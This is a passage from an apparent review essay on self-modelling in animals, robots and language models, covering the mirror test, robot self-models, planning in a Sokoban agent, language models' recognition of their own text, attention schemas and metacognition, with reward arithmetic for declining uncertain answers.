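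Failing the mirror test shows even less than passing it. Li and colleagues point out that the species that fail also discount the effects of their own movements, so they have at least one kind of self-model. An animal might fail because it recognises others by smell, avoids looking strangers in the eye, or doesn't care about a spot of dye.

The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, has made the mirror test harder to interpret. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues injected a brown mark under the skin of the throat of four wrasse. Three scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank after seeing the mark in a mirror. Critics, including Gallup, replied that four fish were too few, that the injection might have irritated the skin, and that fish with parasites scrape themselves anyway. In 2022 Kohda's group tested 14 more fish, and all of them scraped, but only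 when they had a mirror. They ignored blue and green marks, and seeing another fish with a brown mark didn't make them scrape.

These controls deal fairly well with the objection about irritation, but they don't settle what passing the test means. The primatologist Frans de Waal suggested that self-recognition comes in degrees, so a fish might connect the image with its own body without understanding as much as a chimpanzee does. This seems the most sensible reading, because the test measures whether an animal can link a body it sees with a body it feels, and a system could learn that link with few other kinds of self-knowledge.

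### Robots with built-in self-models

If these accounts of animals are right, self-models should be most useful to agents that have complex or changing bodies, have little data to learn from, or have to plan. Engineers have tested parts of this prediction on robots.

The best-known early example is a four-legged robot that Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described in 2006. The robot had no information about how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and searched for simulated bodies that would have tilted the same way. It then chose the next movement so that the remaining candidates' predictions differed as much as possible. Once it had a good candidate, it developed a gait in simulation and used it to walk in reality. When the researchers shortened one of its legs, it revised the model and found a new gait. But the researchers had supplied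 a physics simulator, so the robot only had to work out the details of its body.

Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On the origins of self-modeling*, measured how the benefit of a self-model depends on the body, using six simulated robots that included a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. They trained one learner directly on data from the robot, using a standard reinforcement learning method. For the other, they first used records of random movements to train a self-model, a network that predicts the robot's next sensor readings from its current readings and motor commands. The readings covered the position and speed of each joint and the tilt and velocity of the body. They then trained the second learner with the same reinforcement learning method, using only the self-model's predictions, and tested it on the robot.

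With 1,000 samples, the self-model helped more when the body had more degrees of freedom (the number of ways its joints can move independently). The relationship was nearly linear, with an R² of 0.9, meaning that degrees of freedom accounted for 90% of the variation in the benefit. In a test on a real four-legged robot with 12 joints, using 6,000 samples, the reported improvement was 3,000%. The self-model was also reusable. In simulation, an agent learned to jump from a self-model trained only on random movements, without any new data.

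These results fit the prediction, but a line through six points can fit well by luck. Expressing the benefit as a percentage of what direct learning achieved also exaggerates it where direct learning achieved almost nothing. The real robot never managed to walk without the self-model, and the 3,000% figure is mainly a result of that failure.

*Zero Shot Learning on Simulated Robots* (Kwiatkowski and Lipson, 2019), an earlier study by two members of the same team, shows more clearly how the benefit depends on data. The table gives how many times more data direct learning needed to match the self-model's performance.

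| Body | Motors | Self-model trained on 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3 | 40 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 6 | 118 | 14.7 | 1.67 |
| Ant (four legs) | 8 | 212 | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Humanoid | 17 | 526 | 33.9 | 10 |

The self-model's advantage grows as the body gets more complex and shrinks as data become plentiful. With 100,000 samples, a more efficient method of direct learning beat the self-model on three of the four bodies. A foal has to walk within hours of birth, whereas a simulated agent can fall a hundred million times while learning, so the pressure towards a self-model may be weaker in training than it was in evolution.

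It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from modelling the self. The network that Kwiatkowski and colleagues called a self-model predicted how fast the body would move, which depends on the floor as well as the legs. Their simulations contained little else to predict. The experiment therefore compares learning with and without a predictive model, rather than comparing a model of the self with a model of everything else.

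Nunes, Dehban and colleagues (2024), in *Ego-Foresight*, came closer to isolating the self. They trained simulated robots from camera images. Besides earning reward, the network had to predict future images from its planned actions, using only a small part of its internal description of the scene. That part was too small to represent everything, so it came to represent what the actions made most predictable, which was the robot's own arm. When the robot picked up a hammer, the network also predicted the hammer's motion, as if it were part of the arm, but it didn't do this for a door that the robot pulled open.

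Adding this goal to one reinforcement learning method improved results on 21 of 26 tasks and worsened none. The gains were largest on tasks that required tools. Overall, the modified method also did better than one that trains the network to recognise images without singling out the robot, so extra training on images doesn't fully explain the improvement. If reward alone had already taught the network to represent its own body well, the extra goal should have added little, so ordinary reinforcement learning apparently left a useful self-model unlearned or learned it slowly.

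In all these studies, the designers built the self-model in or trained the network to have one. The same is true of the program in *MARTI-5* (Pivovarov and Shumsky, 2025), which finds its own paddle in the video game Pong. The program keeps only the inputs it can predict much better when it takes its last action into account, which excludes the opponent's paddle. Like AlphaZero, such systems show that a self-model can improve performance, but not that training will produce one unprompted.

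### An agent that learned to represent its own future moves

The best evidence that training can teach a system to predict the effects of its own actions comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained for 250 million moves. The network was model-free, meaning that its designers had given it no component for predicting what would happen, and it learned only from reward.

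Bush and colleagues asked whether the agent would later step onto each square of the grid, and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off that square, and which way. The answers depend on what this particular agent goes on to do, so they can't be worked out from the rules of the game alone. Probes that read the network's activations for a single square predicted the answers far better than probes that read the board. The predicted moves usually joined up into paths from the agent to the boxes and from the boxes to the targets.

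The researchers then edited the activations in levels they had designed with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the direction representing "never stepping here" to squares on the short route. To the first square of the long route, they added the direction representing a step onto it. The agent took the long route and solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size. Similar edits to the planned path of a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random ones.

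The network also improved its plans when it had extra time. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the plan they read from its activations came to match its later actions more closely. The agent began to benefit from waiting at about the same point in training as these representations formed.

These representations pass the three tests. They carry information about the agent's future moves, the agent uses them, and they change when its plan does. But they are an unusual kind of self-knowledge, because they predict the network's behaviour by guiding it, much as a shopping list predicts what its author will buy. Bush and colleagues also found that the network made plans for boxes even on boards from which they had removed the agent. So it may represent what will happen to the boxes without representing much about the agent that will push them.

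The example also helps to separate the conditions in the prediction. Even with a simple, unchanging body and plentiful data, planning was enough for the agent to represent its own future actions, at least in a game where mistakes are permanent and in a network that performs several rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues left open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment, although they found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simplified version of Pac-Man.

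Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues later added detail by partly reverse-engineering a Sokoban network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They found components that extend a planned path one square at a time, and activations whose strength determines which of two competing paths survives. G. and Lindsey found a possible parallel in language models in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026). They gave Llama 3.1 70B open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and sampled 50 answers to each. The pretrained model chose a wide range of topics, whereas the version with further training kept returning to a few. They interpret this as the trained model committing to a topic before it writes its first word.

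### When a model treats its own words as evidence

A language model's output immediately becomes part of its input. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can mislead a model that has learned by predicting what people do.

In their example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's actions, but the records don't show how the expert knew. As an observer, the model correctly gives each box a ½ probability of containing the prize before the expert acts, and when the expert opens box 1, it correctly concludes that the prize is there.

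Now the model has to choose a box itself. It still has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random, say box 1. But in its training data, whenever the expert opened box 1, the prize was inside. If the model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it would the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, when the real probability is still ½. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

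The mathematics shows exactly where the error enters. Let θ be the location of the prize, a the choice and o what the model then observes. An observer of the expert should update its beliefs by

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

A model that made the choice itself should use

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a),

where do(a) means that the choice came from the model and not from someone who knew θ. The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that an expert would make this choice if the prize were at θ. It is evidence when the expert acts, but not when the model does. The model can learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them. Ortega and colleagues compare this correction to the efference copy, since in both cases a system has to avoid mistaking something it did for something that happened in the world.

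For example, a language model that doesn't know where an obscure novelist was born might guess Leeds when asked. In the documents it learned from, people who state a birthplace have usually looked it up. If the model assumes the same of its own guess, it will treat Leeds as established and may go on to describe the novelist's Yorkshire childhood.

The correction isn't always needed. If the question came with a biography of the novelist, the model could take the answer from that, and its own words would add nothing. Sometimes the model's words do make a claim true, as when it writes a story in which the heroine comes from Leeds. The model therefore has to identify which words are its own and whether writing them made them true.

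If training selects for recognising one's own words because this prevents self-delusion, the ability should appear mainly in reinforcement learning, when trusting a bad guess can reduce the model's reward. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the writer of the text may well have known more than the model does, so discounting the text would make the model's predictions worse.

### Do language models recognise their own text?

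Models do poorly when researchers simply ask them who wrote a text. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, identify which of the ten had written a given text. They were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the 10% expected from guessing. In one set of texts, 97.7% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, most models did worse than they would have by always answering no.

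Some of this may be reluctance rather than ignorance. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that it should answer no because claiming authorship without being certain was a bad idea.

Differences in text quality also complicate tests of self-recognition. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* and found that they tend to claim whichever text they think is better. Models therefore look good at recognising their own text when the other author is a weaker model, and worse than chance when it is a stronger one. The researchers used ratings from a public leaderboard to estimate how models would perform if the two authors were equally good. When models compared two texts side by side, 21 of 23 model configurations were still above chance, 17 of them clearly so, so most models have some information about authorship beyond quality. Fine-tuning on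 only about a hundred examples also generally improved recognition, including in formats not used in the fine-tuning.

However, the models may be recognising a style. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various one-sentence summaries of news articles. It claimed its own with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 and almost never claimed those written by people. But it was just as likely to claim summaries by the pretrained version of Llama, which had not been trained further. G. also had the model write summaries in different personas, then asked it about them without the persona. It claimed only 5% of those it had written as a pirate, compared with 89% of those it had written as a librarian. The model seems to judge whether it would normally write such a sentence, which is usually a good guide to whether it did.

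A test like this is unfair to pretrained models, because they haven't learned to answer questions about themselves. G. and Lindsey avoided the problem by measuring the entropy of each model's predictions, which is low when the model is confident about the next token. Five models from different developers read one another's answers to the same 20 questions. Each model was most confident when reading its own answers. The pretrained version of Llama, given the same texts, was about equally confident whoever had written them. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion weights and clear in those with about 70 billion.

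G. and Lindsey then followed the larger Olmo 3 model through its training. The pretrained version showed almost no effect on its own text. After supervised fine-tuning, the effect appeared, but only for text labelled as the model's own message. After DPO, it appeared regardless of the label, and RLVR strengthened it further.

This fits only part of the prediction. The effect came from later training rather than pretraining, but it appeared before reinforcement learning, at stages that don't make the model continue from its own mistakes. G. and Lindsey suggest that it could be a by-product of training on the assistant's messages. Even a pretrained model becomes more confident when it reads predictable text. Training on the assistant's messages makes them more predictable to the model, so it becomes more confident as it reads them, and its own text is the most predictable of all. When the researchers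 steered activations towards the pattern for a surprising token, the model's predictions became less confident, as this explanation implies.

The correction that Ortega and colleagues describe also differs from greater confidence about the next word. A model that has guessed Leeds should remain unsure where the novelist was born, even if it is sure what it will write next.

One experiment by G. and Lindsey looks more like the comparison made with an efference copy. Developers can write the first few words of a model's answer for it, which is called prefilling. The researchers asked Llama to think of a food, started its answer with "Haggis is", and asked afterwards whether someone had prefilled it. In this and four similar cases, Llama gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone had. The researchers then replaced its stored activations for the request with those from a request to describe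 haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four of the five cases and to 0.16 in the other. They could also make the model treat an answer it had chosen freely as prefilled, by replacing the activations so that the request no longer matched the answer.

Lindsey had already suggested that models might recognise their text by checking it against what they had intended to write. These results are consistent with that, but the replaced activations also contain the user's request. Anyone who believed the user had asked about haggis would find "Haggis is" a natural way to begin the answer, without knowing the model's intentions. The model also made the comparison only when it had to report on the answer, whereas a cricket damps its hearing every time it chirps.

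The internal mark that Li and colleagues found on a model's own messages is a better candidate for something that is always active, because it affects the model's predictions even when nobody asks who wrote what. Training on labelled conversations doesn't seem to be enough to produce it, since 12 of the 25 models had such training and lack the mark. The network's architecture doesn't seem to be enough either, because Qwen3.8-27B has the mark and two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture do not. Li and colleagues conjecture that the mark develops when models learn to act as agents, which have to distinguish their own records from web pages, tool results and users' messages, but they did not compare models before and after such training.

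They did show that the mark can matter to a model's success. In a guessing game, either the model or the user wrote a message saying they had picked a secret number, and the other had to guess it. Nobody asked the model who had written the message. Some models with the mark couldn't play the game at all. In those that could, removing the mark from the model's own message or adding it to the user's changed which role the model took, always in the expected direction. A model without the mark sometimes started guessing its own number.

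## Keeping track of one's own attention

Attention gives a few sights, sounds or thoughts much more influence than the rest over what an animal does next. The brain has to control its attention as well as its body, because something like a sudden noise can draw attention away from a task. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that the brain therefore keeps a simplified model of its own attention, called an attention schema. Researchers have built such models into artificial networks, where they sometimes help. There is much less evidence that networks develop them from reward alone.

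### Graziano's theory

In *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024), Graziano compares attention to an arm because both move around and take hold of things. To control an arm, the brain uses a body schema, a simplified model of the arm's shape, position and movement that leaves out the muscles and tendons. This model can be wrong. Some people still feel an arm they have lost because, according to Graziano, their body schema still includes it. An attention schema would similarly represent what attention is on now and predict where it will go next, while leaving out the neurons involved. The brain would keep it up to date without the person having to think about attention.

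Webb and Graziano (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, argue that the brain almost certainly has a model of its own attention, because attention is complex and changeable, the brain has to control it, and efficient control requires an internal model. The claim that efficient control requires a model is the weak step, since the good regulator theorem doesn't establish it. The example of the robot that had to know its own strength suggests more narrowly that a model of attention is useful when the state of attention varies, affects which action is best, and isn't obvious from what the agent can currently see.

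Graziano also uses the attention schema to explain consciousness. He infers that people draw on this model of their attention when they say they are aware of something, and that they describe awareness as vague and non-physical because the model leaves out how attention physically works. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) separates this from the inference that the brain models its attention in order to control it. Only the inference about control bears on whether training would favour an attention schema, and it could be right even if the one about consciousness is wrong.

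The evidence from people doesn't separate the two claims well. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, cite experiments in which something attracted people's attention without their being aware of it. These people couldn't deliberately keep their attention on the thing, ignore it when it was a distraction, or shift attention to one side of it. Wilterson and Graziano conclude that control of attention fails when the attention schema fails. This follows only if a lack of awareness indicates a faulty schema, which is part of the claim about consciousness. In an artificial network, researchers can add or remove the schema directly.

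### An agent with a spotlight

Wilterson and Graziano trained a small network, with three layers of 200 units, to play a game of catch. A ball fell down a grid of 10 by 10 pixels, changing direction at an unpredictable point, and the agent had to move a paddle underneath it. At every step, random noise turned about half the pixels black and made the ball hard to see, except within a square of 3 by 3 pixels, the "spotlight" of attention. The spotlight started on the ball, and the agent could move it by one pixel per step. The agent gained half a point for every step on which the spotlight contained the ball and lost half a point for every other step. It also gained two points for a catch and lost two for a miss.

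A second grid, the agent's attention schema, showed it where its spotlight was. After 150,000 training games, agents with this grid scored about 3.5 out of 5 for keeping the spotlight on the ball, while agents trained with the grid blank scored about 0.4. Blanking the grid after training also greatly reduced the scores of agents that had learned to use it.

Wilterson and Graziano argue that the agents without a schema already had the information they needed, because the spotlight was the one clear patch in the noisy picture. They thought the extra grid might even have slowed learning by giving a small network more inputs to process. They also accept that a larger network or more training might have made the schema unnecessary.

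The reply is partly right, but the second grid is a gauge, like the energy gauge in the earlier example, and it shows the state of the agent's attention directly. Wilterson and Graziano do credit the agent with learning a further, predictive part of the schema, which is its knowledge of how the spotlight, the ball and the reward are related. The experiment therefore shows that a gauge can help a great deal, and that reward alone didn't lead a small network to work out the gauge's reading for itself. However, the agents' memory contained the pictures they had seen but not the moves they had chosen, so they couldn't find the spotlight by adding up its movements, as an animal with efference copies could.

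### Can reward alone produce a schema?

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, adapted the game to find out whether an agent would develop a schema for itself. They replaced the automatic display in the second grid with a black square that the agent could move. The square started each game in the same position as the spotlight, and both moved down one row per step, straight or diagonally. The agent was not rewarded for where it placed the square. The table gives the average scores when each pixel outside the spotlight had a 50% chance of being black.

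| Agent | Spotlight on the ball (maximum 4) | Catching (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a square it could move | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Same agent, square moved at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Trained without a square | −0.39 | −0.84 |
| Trained with a square that always copied the spotlight | 3.73 | 1.77 |

The agent clearly used the square, and did about as well with it as with a schema that the designers had wired in. Piefke and colleagues trained a separate network to work out the spotlight's position from the square. The network was right 61% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the set-up, because a square that started in the right place and then moved at random still gave 40%. The square also complemented the picture rather than simply following the spotlight. The spotlight's position could be worked out 60% of the time from the picture alone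 and 81% from both together.

The square was most useful at intermediate levels of noise, as the narrower claim predicts. With no noise, the agent can see the ball wherever the spotlight is. When every pixel outside the spotlight is black, the spotlight stands out and the agent doesn't need to keep track of it. In the all-black condition the square still carried information about the spotlight, but that information was of little use, since moving the square at random hardly affected the score.

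This is the best evidence that reward can produce an attention schema, but the agent may have used the square partly to remember where the ball had been. The network had no memory of its own, so the square was its main way of carrying information from one step to the next. And because a successful agent keeps the spotlight on the ball, a record of the ball's past positions is also a fairly good record of the spotlight's. Pushing the spotlight off the ball during a game would help to separate the two explanations, since an agent that was tracking its attention should correct for the push.

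Piefke and colleagues also point out that they gave the agent a ready-made square of the right size with only three possible moves, and that they had yet to test whether a schema would develop in an unstructured memory. They suggest that a larger network, or one with a memory, might infer the spotlight's position from its inputs and benefit less from the square.

### Schemas for agents that work together

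A model of attention could also help an agent deal with others, because attention is a good predictor of behaviour. Webb and Graziano give the example of a person on safari who sees a lion paying close attention to them and should get back in the car. If the brain uses the same machinery to model its own attention and that of others, then learning to model one should help with modelling the other.

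Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, tested this with teams of agents that had to avoid ghosts. Each agent saw only part of the map, and the whole team lost points for every ghost in any agent's view. The attention schema was a small network with a memory. It learned to predict the output of the agent's attention and could switch parts of that attention off. The schema didn't arise from reward alone, because its training included a penalty equal to the squared difference between the predicted and actual outputs. They compared this design with four others, three of which had the same kind of extra network connected differently, so it's less likely that any benefit came merely from a bigger network.

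The attention schema did best over ten training runs, and a version of it also did best in a second game where two agents cleaned a maze. But Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage over the other designs marginal. Variants did worse when the extra network predicted attention but couldn't change it, which suggests that control mattered at least as much as prediction.

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a similar design in networks with transformer-style attention that classified photographs, for example as golf balls or garbage trucks. Predicting their own attention counted for 5% of the training objective and classification for the other 95%. The schema made no significant difference to how well the networks classified photographs.

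An attention schema did help when one network had to judge another's attention. The judge saw a record of the other network's attention and had to decide whether it was real or shuffled. When neither network had a schema, the judge was right 52.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 54.6% when only the judge had a schema, 70.6% when only the network being judged had one, and 80.9% when both did. So most of the benefit came from the judged network's attention being easier to judge, perhaps because learning to predict itself makes a network more regular.

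The schema networks could switch off some of their attention scores before the judge saw them, whereas the networks without a schema sent their scores unaltered. Switching off many of the scores may itself have made the real patterns easier to tell from shuffled ones, whether or not the network could predict its own attention.

In the last experiment, pairs of networks coloured in a picture together. They earned points for each new pixel and lost points when both chose the same one. Pairs earned an average of 2.04 points when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. Farrell and colleagues argued that a schema doesn't help only by making the network more complex, because it gave no advantage when they retrained the networks on a different set of photographs. This is reasonable evidence against a general benefit from complexity, but it doesn't rule out that the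 switching helped with these particular tasks.

### Why a transformer may not need one

The spotlight in the game of catch moves one pixel at a time, so a mistake on one step puts it in the wrong place for the next. Attention in a transformer works differently. For each new token, the network computes a query vector q and compares it with a key vector kᵢ for every earlier token i. It turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one,

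aᵢ = softmax(q · kᵢ / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors, and passes on the weighted sum Σ aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the information that token i offers. At the next token it computes all the weights again. If it gave too little weight to an important sentence a moment ago, nothing prevents it from giving that sentence a large weight now.

A transformer's attention varies a great deal, but its previous state does not directly limit its next one, which removes the main reason for keeping track of it. Earlier attention still has indirect effects because it shapes the network's stored activations and the words it has written, but the network can use both without representing how it produced them.

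Farrell and colleagues argue that such differences in mechanism don't matter much. In both brains and transformers, attention determines which information affects behaviour, so a model of attention should help to predict behaviour. This is a good reason to expect such a model to help agents predict one another, but a weaker reason to expect it to help with control. Their own networks classified photographs no better with a schema than without one.

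In *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025) report results that seem to point the other way. They added a module to transformers that compresses the attention scores into a limited set of learned patterns, reconstructs the scores from these patterns and adds the result to the original scores. In tests where one image network had to do several tasks, the module raised accuracy from 78.7% to 96.7% on pictures of dot patterns. It added about ten points on another dataset, where results varied widely between runs, and less than one point on the other four. On deliberately misleading images, the module helped against one method of attack but sometimes hurt performance against another.

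Saxena and colleagues also reported gains on language tasks, mostly of less than one percentage point. But by their description, the last layer of the comparison network started from random weights, while the network with the module kept its pretrained weights. This difference could explain gains of that size. In the image experiments, the comparison network lacked the module. The improvements may therefore come from extra capacity, or from compression that filters out noise, rather than from a model of the network's own attention.

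Some researchers think large language models have already developed something like an attention schema. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* that the largest models can observe their attention and shift it when researchers disturb their internal activity. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Graziano, describe an experiment that comes close to this in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They steered Llama 3.3 70B towards an irrelevant topic while it was answering a question. In 3.8% of cases the model interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, even though the steering continued. Smaller models did this less often. They also found 26 internal features that seemed to be involved, and removing these made the model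 try again 25% less often.

So the model has some internal means of returning to the topic. But it can notice that an answer has gone off topic just by reading the answer. McKenzie and colleagues found that recent on-topic text doesn't fully explain how the model then stays on topic, so some further process may also be involved, though not necessarily one that represents attention.

Language models might still benefit from better control of attention. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of words that spell out a different colour, so they must suppress the habit of reading the word. Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reports that the accuracy of models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 fell almost to zero as the lists got longer, whereas people's accuracy stayed stable. The title overstates the result, since newer models have replaced these and a failure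 in a few models can't show that the flaw is inherent. The result also doesn't show that a model of attention would fix the problem, but it does suggest that computing attention afresh at every token doesn't guarantee that a model attends to the right information.

The stronger reason for a transformer to plan its attention is that consulting every earlier token takes a lot of memory traffic when a document is long. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) divided long documents into numbered segments of about 2,000 tokens and told models to write down which segments they needed as they worked. Software then hid the other segments until the model listed different ones. Without extra training, Gemma-4-31B consulted 45.8% fewer tokens in total, and its accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points. For Qwen-3.6-27B, the figures were 19.6% and 2.1 points.

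These models could evidently plan where to look, although they may have relied more on knowledge of the document than on knowledge of their own attention. Hiding text also made them slightly less accurate. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting the right token or reaching the right answer without penalizing it for the text it consults, so it does little to encourage this kind of planning.

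If training did penalise a model for each token it consulted, a model that had closed a document and then needed a date it hadn't copied down would have to detect that the date was no longer available and reopen the right segment instead of guessing. Even then, it might not need an internal attention schema, because its own written requests would record which segments were open.

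## Knowing what one knows and does not know

Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own knowledge and act on the result. For example, an animal that can tell it has forgotten where it stored food can decide whether to search or give up. Animals can't describe their doubts, so researchers study metacognition by letting them decline a test. The same setup can be used to work out the exact conditions under which reward favours tracking one's own confidence. The usual ways of scoring language models mostly don't meet these conditions.

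### Animals that can decline a test

*The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) revisits a 1995 experiment in which the psychologist David Smith and colleagues played tones to a bottlenose dolphin called Natua. Natua had to touch one paddle if the tone was 2,100 Hz and another if it was lower. A third paddle replaced the trial with an easy one. Natua used it most when the tone was about 2,085 Hz, which he could hardly tell from 2,100 Hz. On these trials he also swam hesitantly and waggled his head.

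Robert Hampton tested memory in rhesus monkeys in 2001. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a test in which it had to pick out that picture from others. A right answer earned a favourite food, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining the test always earned a less attractive food. On some trials the monkey had to take the test, and it did worse on these than on the tests it chose, especially after long delays. Hampton also included trials with no picture to remember, and the monkeys declined these far more often than ordinary trials with the same delay.

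Foote and Crystal adapted this design in *Metacognition in the Rat* (2007). Their rats heard a noise lasting between two and eight seconds and had to press one lever if it was short and another if it was long. The rats got six pellets for a right answer, none for a wrong one and three for declining the test. They declined most often when the noise was of medium length, and on these hard trials they were more accurate when they had chosen to take the test.

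### Doubt or a learned response

Hampton himself urged caution in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009). He distinguished private information, which only the animal has, from public information, which an observer could use equally well. The dolphin might have learned that tones just below 2,100 Hz rarely led to a reward, and so have been reacting to the tone rather than to its own uncertainty.

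Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, describes a more general alternative, which Smith's own group published in 2008. On this account, each possible response has a strength, and the animal makes the strongest one. For the rats, "short" is strong after very short noises, "long" is strong after very long ones, and both are weak in the middle. Past rewards give "decline" a low, constant strength, so the rat declines when the other two responses are weaker. This also explains the difference in accuracy between chosen and forced tests. The same noise makes a clearer impression on some trials than on others, and the rat chooses the test when the impression is clear, whereas forced tests also include the unclear trials. Two years after reporting that rats know when they don't know, Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in Animals*, concluded that low-level mechanisms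 were enough to explain the existing data.

Other experiments are harder to explain this way. In one, described by Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) in *Animal Metacognition*, monkeys judged whether the dots in a box were sparse or dense. They got no feedback until the end of a block of trials, when all the rewards came first and then all the penalties, so they couldn't connect an outcome with a particular box. One of the two monkeys still declined the trials he found difficult. He declined equally often at two densities where he was right 95% and 24% of the time, so he wasn't just avoiding boxes with a bad record. But his doubts were also a poor guide to his mistakes, since he should have declined much more often at the second density.

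Researchers have also interfered with memory and confidence directly. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) describes a monkey that continued to decline tests appropriately when magnetic stimulation of its brain disrupted its memory, although no cue on the screen could have revealed the disruption. In other monkeys, disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex made confidence less accurate without making answers worse. Monkeys were also more confident about high-contrast pictures but did not remember them better. Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor their own cognition, while the results for capuchin monkeys are mixed.

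Crystal doesn't think a consensus settles the matter. He points out that the response-strength model also predicts Hampton's results, including those from the trials without a picture, if the strength of a fading memory replaces the impression made by a noise. But the model then includes a simple self-model, because the animal decides whether to take the test using information about itself, the strength of its memory, which changes when the memory fades. The model doesn't include any understanding by the animal that it is uncertain. The psychologist Josef Perner calls this the difference between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. Reward depends only on declining at the right times, so training doesn't directly favour a self-model that includes this understanding.

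### When reward favours tracking confidence

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and declining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p),

which is more than zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). If a wrong answer costs three points, for example, it is worth answering only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

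Suppose an agent has a 0.9 chance of being right on half the questions and a 0.3 chance on the other half, and nothing about the questions shows which are which. A fixed policy treats all questions alike, while a self-monitoring one answers only when the agent's chance of being right is high enough.

| Cost of a wrong answer, c | Answer if p is above | Always answering | Best fixed policy | Self-monitoring |
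|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

When c is 3, always answering loses 0.6 points per question, so the best fixed policy is to decline everything and earn 0. The self-monitoring agent answers the half it knows and earns ½ × (0.9 − 3 × 0.1) = 0.3. When c is 0, guessing costs nothing, and monitoring adds nothing to the 0.6 that the agent gets by always answering. Monitoring is also useless when mistakes are so costly that even the well-known questions aren't worth answering. In this example it helps only if c is between about 0.43 and 9, and it helps most at 1.5. (People also use confidence to decide whose judgement to trust, but this benefit doesn't depend on other people.)

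By this standard, the rats had little to gain from declining. Declining earned three pellets. A right answer earned three more than that and a wrong one three fewer, so c was 1 and the threshold was 0.5. But even a rat that pressed one of the two levers at random would be right half the time, so declining could hardly increase the average number of pellets it earned, though it could make its food supply steadier or save it some effort.

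The calculation also assumes that the agent can't recognise the hard questions from features of the questions alone. If they were all long multiplications, it could learn to decline long multiplications without monitoring anything about itself.

An agent that can look things up benefits from tracking its confidence, even if wrong answers carry no penalty. If c is 0 in the same example, and looking up an answer always gives the right one but subtracts 0.4 points, the agent averages 0.6 points whether it never looks or always looks. If it looks only when unsure, it averages ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.75. Great apes behave roughly this way when an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes. Subias and colleagues report that apes look into the tubes more often if they didn't see where the food went. When looking takes more effort, they make fewer unnecessary looks but keep making the necessary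 ones. We therefore expect reinforcement learning to favour tracking confidence in language models that can search or run calculations, provided that the extra steps reduce their reward.

### Why pretraining rewards accurate probabilities

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. Pretraining rewards this directly. Suppose that a sentence continues in a certain way in a fraction q of documents, and the model gives that continuation probability p. Its average loss is

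−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p equals q. If q is 0.6, for example, a model that says 0.9 has an average loss of 0.98, while one that says 0.6 has a loss of 0.67.

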